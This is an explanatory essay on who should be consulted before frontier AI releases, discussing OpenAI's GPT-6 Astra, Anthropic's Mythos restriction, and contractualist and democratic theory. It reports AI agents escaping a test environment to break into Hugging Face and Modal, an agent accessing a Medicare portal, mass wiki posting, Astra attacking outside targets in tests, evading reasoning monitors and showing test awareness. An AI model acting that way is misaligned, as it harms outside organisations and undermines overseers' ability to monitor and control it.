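# Stakeholder consultation and shared responsibility in decisions to release frontier AI

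## What a release decision is and who takes it

A release decision is a decision to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available to more users, from a few selected partners up to the general public, or to publish the model so that anyone can download it. A small number of companies make the decisions with the largest stakes. These frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train models among the most capable of their time. A release can also affect people who never use the model, such as the customers of a bank whose software an attacker breaks into with the model's help. Most of these people hear of the decision when the company announces it. A company could consult them first, give somebody a right to object, or let a group decide instead of one person. Whether any of this would make a release easier to justify depends in part on how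 companies decide now.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A developer therefore cannot list in advance what people will do with a model. Its capabilities also vary with how users phrase their requests, which tools they connect and what software they build around it. The paper finds that most organisations do not work systematically through the possible misuses. Whoever decides on a release must do so without knowing many of the consequences.

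### The options, and which of them a company can undo

A developer can choose among several degrees of access and often moves through them in order. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, comes before release and sometimes replaces it.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's staff and the automated agents that work for them | All further use |
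| Selected partners | Outside organisations that the developer picks one by one | Their access, at short notice |
| Restricted access | A wider group, with some functions blocked or open to vetted users only | Access; the developer can also tighten or loosen the limits |
| General availability | Anyone who signs up or pays, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Access, at a cost to customers who have come to rely on it |
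| Published weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing that others have already copied |
| Withdrawal | Nobody, or only an earlier and smaller circle | The withdrawal itself: the developer can restore access |

The important distinction is whether the developer publishes the model's weights. While the weights stay on the developer's computers, users send requests and receive answers, and the developer can refuse further requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its latest flagship model, describes pausing single conversations, moving an account to stricter settings, and suspending or banning it. Once the weights are public, users can run their own copies and retrain them to remove refusals. Theft of the weights has the same effect without anyone deciding to release them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a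 research organisation that tests AI models, found measures to secure the weights in eleven of twelve companies' policies.

Even when a company can withdraw access to a model, it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Someone who has used a model to write a working attack on a piece of software keeps the attack after their account is closed. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before its monitoring system intervenes. A model kept inside a company can also cause harm outside it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Starting with a small group of users still allows time to discover problems while few people can exploit them.

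### From evaluation to the board

Most frontier developers now follow a written procedure before releasing a trained model. The procedure is based on a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, which safeguards those capabilities trigger and who decides. METR dates the first such policy to September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to adopt one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined them later, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to define tiers of risk. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

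The procedure varies between companies, but it generally starts with evaluation, followed by a comparison with thresholds, a recommendation, and an executive decision, with oversight by the board. Evaluators first test what the model can do in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. It is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, and OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better tools or prompts might bring out more. The company then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework, which are the levels of capability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey had such thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment.

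OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm considerably worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it, whether or not it plans a release.

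At OpenAI, the next step is a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may approve a deployment, ask for further evaluation or ask for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI committed its leadership to briefing the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so at least some of the committee's information about a release comes from the people whose decision it oversees.

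OpenAI's leadership judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard sets no numerical limit. Test scores inform the decision, but how much remaining risk to accept, and for what benefit, is a judgement about values as well as facts. Setting the test thresholds also takes judgement, and OpenAI consults outsiders about this fairly early. It set provisional pass marks for two new tests of Critical biological capability after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

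Ziosi and colleagues note that most general standards for risk management include "communication and consultation" as an activity that accompanies every stage, but they leave it out of their own review to keep its scope manageable. Consultation, including with the people who would bear the risk, is not among the nine elements that METR found common to frontier safety policies. The closest element is accountability, which covers internal and external oversight of whether a company follows its policy. Individual companies may consult more widely than their policies require.

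### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how the procedure works in a hard case. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. The release is unusually well documented, mostly by OpenAI.

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has Critical cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction alone. Without waiting for proof that Astra could do either, OpenAI paused internal work with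 the model that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. The post lists OpenAI as its author and does not name the person or people who made the decision. The company referred to expert assessments without identifying the experts, and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing.

OpenAI disclosed the larger pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training through rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The new precautions included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated added about 20% to the computing cost of the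 activity it covered. The company restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In its posts, OpenAI again used "we" to describe who took these actions. It wrote that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but it did not name anyone outside the company whom it had consulted about the pause or the restart.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. For the first conclusion, the company relied on benchmarks and on its own experts, who had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. For the second, it cited, among other evidence, a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared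 with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, Reuters quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president overseeing safety work, and Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at the company, but does not report that either of them made the decision.

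Two days later OpenAI released the model. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that it went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept attacks under the ordinary safeguards, which restrict cyber functions, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders. Releasing Astra therefore involved at least two decisions, one about what all users would get and one about what vetted defenders would get.

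The clearest public statement about who decided is one sentence in the OpenAI system card. OpenAI writes that an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. It gives no names or date there, and its three posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the board. A reader can therefore identify the offices involved and match two of them to the steps in the framework, but cannot tell which person would be accountable if the judgement proved wrong.

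The card covers outside involvement in much more detail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how Astra behaved in simulated cyber exercises. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days for its tests. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence, partly because Astra often showed awareness of being tested. In tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts had found more capability against such targets, and the company acted on that more alarming result. Other organisations tested the model's biological knowledge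 or tried to break its safeguards, and 25 scientific and biosecurity specialists attended a workshop on future biological threats.

All of them answered questions about what the model could do, how it behaved or how someone might misuse it. OpenAI does not describe asking any of them whether it should release Astra. The makers of the browser and the operating system had an obvious stake, but OpenAI told them about the flaws so that they could repair them, which was notification rather than consultation. The wider public had two days between the announcement and the first release, and OpenAI published the system card with the detailed evidence only on the day of that release. OpenAI continued to clarify the evidence afterwards, adding on 9 September that the absence of failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, did not establish reliability in other settings.

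OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor, but could sometimes evade monitoring of its written reasoning when testers instructed it to. OpenAI judged the better behaviour a sufficient reason to go ahead. Someone who runs a hospital network might have weighed the two findings differently, and so might a security engineer eager to use the model for defence. Neither had a role in the procedure, which drew on outside knowledge at several points but left the final judgement to the company's leadership. What would consulting others, or deciding jointly with them, add to this procedure?

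## What makes a decision to impose risk justifiable

Whether a company should consult people about a release depends on what makes the decision a good one. A decision can turn out well, be reasonable on the evidence, follow from a fair procedure, or win people's acceptance, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, if a company releases a powerful model and nobody is harmed, it may have tested the model carefully or been lucky. It may have listened to hospitals and banks first or to nobody, and the public may approve of the release or know nothing about it.

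Outcomes are the easiest of the four to observe, but they depend on luck as well as judgement. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Can Say No?* that a public review after a serious failure should judge the decision rather than its outcome. The reviewers would ask whether the people in charge disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left their critics alone. Judging by outcomes also distorts behaviour. Some surgeons, for example, turn away the sickest patients to improve their record. An AI company held accountable only for harm would have a similar reason to withhold a useful model.

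A decision is justifiable if those who make it can defend it to the people it affects with reasons that those people could not reasonably reject. This differs from acceptance, or perceived legitimacy, which is the degree to which people believe that a company decided properly. They may believe it because the company misled them, so experiments on perceived fairness cannot settle whether a procedure was fair.

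### The argument for a fair procedure

The argument for giving outsiders a part in release decisions has five premises:

1. A release imposes risk on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Whoever imposes a risk on others owes them a justification.
3. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.
4. Where they disagree, the decision-maker's own judgement is not enough, and a fair procedure is needed.
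5. A fair procedure gives the people affected a hearing and a chance to object.

If all five hold, a company that releases a dangerous model without consulting anyone outside the company has not justified the release, even if no harm follows.

The word "imposes" in the first premise is defensible even though a model usually harms a bystander only when somebody misuses it. The attacker then bears much of the blame, but the developer makes the attack easier and can foresee it, which is why safety frameworks contain thresholds for misuse. A better objection is that the risk may be small. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by participants in a Carnegie Endowment meeting, argues that release decisions should depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other tools. In July 2024 the participants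 tentatively judged that there was no compelling evidence that any major AI company had published the weights of a model it clearly should have kept back. An ordinary model may add almost no risk, in which case the original argument requires very little. That argument applies most strongly to models above the thresholds in a developer's own framework.

### What the company could say to the people at risk

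Some moral theories reject the second premise. A consequentialist judges a release by its expected results for everyone taken together. The company would estimate each possible harm and benefit, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. An advantage of this method is that it counts the harm done by caution, such as software flaws that defenders fail to find because they lack the model. But the total can hide who bears the harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. If there are enough headaches, a utilitarian must let Ann die. Similarly, small conveniences for a very large number of users could outweigh ruin for a few people who never used the model.

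In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2003) proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which is overridden only when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger each other, but each of them also gets to travel. On this view, a developer must show that the people exposed to the risk gain, not only society as a whole. If a release makes a hospital patient's records easier to steal, that patient must gain from the release itself or from the wider system it belongs to.

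T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also puts individuals first. As the philosopher Jussi Suikkanen summarises it, whether an action is right depends on whether one could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so many weak objections do not add up to a strong one. This works well when everyone knows what will happen, but with risk, contractualists must decide whether to consider people's objections before the event (ex ante) or after it, when some have been harmed (ex post).

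Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). His main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless somebody vaccinates them. Rüger retells the example and rates a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0.

| Vaccine | What it does | Value to each child beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but paralyses one leg | 8 |
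| 2 | Gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| 3 | Leaves 999,000 children in full health; 1,000 children, whose names are known, die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

About 1,000 children will die if Vaccine 2 is used, and it is practically certain that at least one will. Someone who reasons ex post therefore chooses Vaccine 1, because that child's objection is stronger than any objection to a paralysed leg. Frick chooses Vaccine 2, because we can truthfully tell every child that it is the better bet for them. He rejects Vaccine 3 because we could not say this to the 1,000 children who are certain to die under it. Scanlon originally reasoned ex post, but later changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's paper.

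A release resembles Vaccine 2 if everyone stands to gain more than they risk and nobody can tell who will be unlucky. It resembles Vaccine 3 if some of the losers can be identified in advance, such as a water company that runs old software it cannot repair. The developer cannot justify the release to that company's customers by saying it was in their interest.

Rüger thinks Frick's view gives too much weight to whether anyone knows who the victims will be. In one of his cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. A bystander must choose between a single shot, which will kill the person behind ordinary glass, and 25 shots, which will leave the others alive but disfigured, at 9.5 on the scale. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, both ex ante and ex post contractualists would save that person. If the boxes are opaque, every hostage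 has a 1 in 26 chance of dying from the single shot. The single shot then has an expected value of about 9.62 for each hostage, against 9.52 for the 25 shots, so ex ante contractualists would choose the single shot. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter and recommends an amended ex post approach.

If a company has a better justification for imposing a risk when it does not know who will suffer, it has a reason not to consult the people who might be harmed. Frick can partly avoid this result because he allows a decision-maker to remain ignorant of the victims' identities only if finding out would be unjustifiably costly. Asking hospitals and water companies how a model might hurt them costs little compared with training it.

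James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. Allowing ex post objections would rule out most public policy, while a purely ex ante view becomes hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen suggests counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. A company releasing a model would then need one justification for the people who face the risk and another, perhaps including compensation, for those the release eventually harms. The second premise holds in all these versions, though a strict consequentialist will still reject it.

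### When reasonable people disagree

The third premise is the easiest to defend. Bateman and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, agreed that release decisions rest on imperfect information and therefore reflect the decision-makers' tolerance of risk, and called them "value judgments". Better tests would settle some disputes, but recent models are harder to test. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concedes that its conclusions about its models' capabilities depend increasingly on subjective judgement. Experts can also be wrong, and Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for a layperson this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk. Someone who trusts a developer's tests less than the developer does is not necessarily making a mistake.

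The fourth premise is more controversial. Car makers and chemical companies make decisions about other people's safety every day without holding hearings. They can do so because legislators and regulators have usually limited the risk through rules that the public had some part in making. Where the law sets an acceptable level of risk, a company may only need to respect it. But California's law on safety frameworks leaves much of the judgement about acceptable risk to the company, so the premise holds for that judgement.

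Health services face a comparable problem when they decide which treatments to fund. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed an answer that they called accountability for reasonableness. People who cannot agree on the right allocation may still agree on a fair way to reach one, and Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for it:

- **Publicity:** the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone.
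- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet varied needs with limited resources.
- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

The release of GPT-6 Astra did fairly well on relevance and publicity, though the publicity came late. But a hospital that disagreed with OpenAI's reasons had nowhere to appeal.

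The four conditions do not transfer easily to AI releases. A health service has members and a budget, and patients who lose a treatment belong to the same scheme as those who gain one. A release puts at risk people in other countries who share no institution with the developer, so it is unclear who would enforce anything. A developer could also meet all four conditions and still decide badly or favour the powerful. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of the document in which Anthropic lays down how its models should behave, argues that transparency does not make a company's principles for its models legitimate. On that view, only democratic authorisation gives anyone the right to set them, however conscientious the company. Applied to releases, this standard would condemn the launch of a harmless model along with a dangerous one, so it is more convincing for decisions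 with very large stakes.

The premise about being heard needs separate support, because none of the four conditions requires anyone to consult before deciding. A coin toss can be fair without a hearing when people have equal claims, but a developer does not know in advance how strong other people's claims are. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), Hansson sorts people into those exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and looks for problematic combinations of these roles. A developer that decides and profits while others bear the risk is an obvious candidate. It has the least reason to look for objections, and the people exposed often know things that it does not. Even a consequentialist can accept this argument for a hearing, provided that hearings improve decisions enough to justify the delay.

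### Consent and public buy-in

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, explains that requiring actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. Doctors can ask for consent before an operation, which affects one patient, but a release can affect almost anyone who depends on a computer. A single refusal would stop the release, even if other people were counting on the model to find the flaws in their software. Nobody would have asked those people to consent to going without it.

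The alternative is hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they considered the matter under suitable conditions. This avoids the veto, but nobody has actually agreed to anything. A developer that appeals to hypothetical consent is claiming to have good reasons for imposing the risk, and it still has to state them.

A population can also agree collectively, through a vote or some other sign of broad support. The best-known demand for such agreement in AI is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks), "not lifted before there is" both broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders,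 policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, objected that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

Because the statement joins the two conditions with "and", neither scientists nor the public could lift the prohibition alone. Both conditions must also be met before development, long before any release. But the statement does not specify which public's buy-in is needed, how large a majority it would take or who would measure it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Such a poll records what people think at one moment, perhaps after hearing about the subject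 for the first time. Of the four qualities of a decision, the statement requires good evidence and acceptance but omits the procedure that would connect them.

### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, unlike the companies discussed so far, which release models too readily. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before allowing wide internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it for defensive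 security work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

On the evidence, this was a reasonable decision. Anyone who could use the model to repair a flaw could also use it to attack, and Anthropic could widen access later. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay published after Anthropic released a public version of the model two months later, expressed sympathy for cynics who regard warnings like Anthropic's as marketing. But outside organizations also provided evidence for the warnings. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a version of Firefox while testing the model.

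The outcome is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75.

Anthropic decided on its own authority to hold the model back. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, so the policy did not oblige the company to withhold the model or to keep withholding it. The policy assigns the final risk assessment to a Responsible Scaling Officer, but on access the card says only that "we decided". Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model, and it suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work on large-scale cybersecurity.

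In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Simon Willison, a developer outside the partnership, called the decision to restrict access a reasonable trade-off and wrote that he could live with it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, described the same decision as a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. A 2026 opinion piece in UN Today objected that a private company had chosen who got access without a government mandate or international oversight.

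These critics have a point, but it applies more narrowly than they suggest. Withholding a model leaves most people facing roughly the risks they faced before, so the first premise barely applies to it. Choosing who gets the model is different, because those chosen can protect themselves first. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in the first group. A hospital could have objected in April that it was being left exposed. Anthropic could have answered that hospitals benefit when the makers of widely used software repair it. Whether that answer was good enough depends on facts about hospital software that hospitals know best.

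Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. A developer focused on how fast its model finds flaws could easily underestimate this burden on maintainers.

Anthropic met two of Daniels and Sabin's conditions by giving reasons that were public and relevant. It let some outsiders apply for access, but this did not amount to an appeals process, and no outside body enforced anything. A company facing an urgent danger can defend a temporary restriction on those terms, but the defence weakens the longer the restriction lasts and the more it decides who is protected. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security teams that qualify, which at least gives excluded organisations an ongoing way to seek access.

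Objections can change such decisions even after a release. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic told users when this happened, unless it suspected them of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how AI researchers protested against this exception, and Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard.

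Moving a decision from a company to a government does not by itself make the procedure fair. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the United States still had no clear answer on who should make such a decision, on what evidence, or how the public would know it was justified.

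### If rivals release anyway

A common objection to consultation is that if a rival is going to release a comparable model anyway, a company that stops to consult people loses ground and protects nobody. Anthropic itself gave grounds for this objection in June, when it said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this reasoning about the pace of development, agreeing that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

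The objection that a rival would soon release a similar model anyway is weaker when applied to a single release. Even if the rival's model would be equally capable and have equal safeguards, releasing six months earlier exposes people to six months of additional risk, which is a long time when a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair. The prediction also comes from companies with an interest in believing it, and if they all act on it, they make it true. GPT-6 Astra did arrive by September, but OpenAI too reserved the most dangerous functions for a small group.

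"Somebody else would have done it" is a reason a company can give to someone its model harmed only if that person would have been about as badly off without the release. This can be true when an equally dangerous model is already freely available, because one more adds little risk. The company then owes correspondingly less consultation. Before that point, competition may leave less time for consultation, but it does not justify skipping it or keeping secret who made the decision and why. Rosenbacke and colleagues designed their first step, publishing decision records, so that a company could take it alone without slowing down.

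## Who counts as an affected party

If the people a release affects should have a hearing, the developer needs to know who they are. Customers are easy to find because they have accounts, but a patient whose hospital is attacked may have no dealings with the developer and may never learn that a model played a part. Political theorists have long argued over the similar question of who should have a say in a democratic decision, and their answers range from a small group to almost everyone alive.

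### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to an intuition about what democracy is good for: people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they live at the mercy of forces they barely control. The principle often conflicts with the usual practice of giving votes only to members of a state. If a country dams a river, for example, farmers downstream in the next country have no vote on the dam.

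The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), argued that the principle of giving a say to everyone affected by a decision includes far more people than it seems to. If only those actually affected may take part, nobody can identify them until the decision has been made, and the decision may depend on who took part. For example, a model's release might endanger water companies only if the developer leaves certain functions open, and the developer might have closed those functions if it had consulted water companies first. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision.

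This is a serious problem for a principle meant to define an electorate. It matters less for consultation, because a developer can publish its reasons and invite comments without first deciding who is entitled to reply. But it cannot seek out eight billion people, so it still has to decide whom to approach. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether people count as affected when a decision only might affect them. They favour weighting votes by how strongly a decision affects each voter. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* narrows the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. On either view, a developer should try harder to hear from a hospital than from a user who dislikes a chatbot's tone.

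### Narrower tests

One alternative is to count only the people who have to obey a rule. This works fairly well for laws, although some laws bind foreigners too. But when a developer releases a model, the only people who have to follow its rules are users, who accept its terms. The test would therefore give users a say but exclude the owner of a website that somebody attacks with the model.

Other tests are based on the risk itself. A developer could count the people who face a serious risk, judged by its probability and severity, or those who cannot reasonably avoid the risk. The table applies all three tests to six groups, all of which the strict all-affected principle would include.

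| Group | Subject to the developer's rules? | Serious risk? | Can they avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Yes | Usually not, unless they rely on the model for something important | Yes, by leaving |
| Non-users who depend on computers | No | Small for most, severe for a few | No |
| Workers whose tasks the model can do | Only if they use it | Possible loss of income | Partly, by changing jobs |
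| Maintainers of attacked software | Only if they use it | Yes | Hardly |
| People in countries without a say | Only if they use it | As elsewhere, or worse where defences are weak | No |
| Future people | No | Only if the harm lasts | No |

Paying users pass the first test but mostly fail the other two. Developers already hear from them, since they can complain or cancel. Maintainers are the clearest contrast. They are few and easy to contact, and they bear a heavy burden, as Anthropic learned when some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

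Workers who may lose jobs to a model are harder to classify. A new bakery can ruin an old one, but few people think it should have consulted its competitor first. Some workers have a stronger complaint than the old baker because the developer has used their work as well as competing with them. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) describes writers whose work developers used for training without payment, and who may then lose jobs to the resulting models.

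The serious-risk test also gives different results for individuals and for groups. Suppose a release gives each of 100,000 hospitals and utilities a 1 in 10,000 chance of a damaging attack. Each faces only a small risk and might reasonably say it has more urgent concerns, but an association representing all of them would expect about ten attacks. A developer should therefore apply the test to groups as well as individuals, or it could impose a lot of harm without finding anyone it needed to consult.

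Future people cannot take part under any test. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that this does not count against the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. A common argument for such views is that large changes today alter who is later born, so those people cannot complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Even if this is correct, it does not apply to children already alive. They may live for decades with a model whose weights a company has published, and they are unlikely to answer a consultation.

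### Hugging Face and Medicare

In two cases in 2026, unreleased OpenAI models harmed outsiders. In one of them, agents running mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release broke into Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research also investigated the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials used by its services. At that point, Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected its customers or partners. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

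According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, then notified Hugging Face and told the public on 21 July. By then, Hugging Face's users had known about the intrusion for five days, but not its source. The agents had also taken control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud platform. By the end of the month, OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

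Safeguards on other models affected Hugging Face too. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands, so they turned to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights. A developer that consulted Hugging Face only as a possible victim would miss its interest in capable models for defence.

News took much longer to reach the Australian government. On 19 June, Canberra time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct much of what followed.

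| Date in 2026 | Who found out | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody yet: OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff, who opened the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | 92 |
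| 24 September | The Australian public | 97 |

OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach. Most of the 97 days passed before OpenAI sent its email, but nine were spent inside the government.

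OpenAI's explanation shows how a company's idea of who is affected determines whom it tells. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That made sense if the affected party was the team running the server, but was inadequate if the affected parties included a government and the citizens who trust it with their health data. Kwon called the response "not good enough", as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported, and promised to notify affected parties even before OpenAI fully understood an incident. In a later case, OpenAI alerted New South Wales within 48 hours.

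Less prominent victims may hear nothing from the developer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that notification is currently at their discretion, and that the government plans to make it compulsory.

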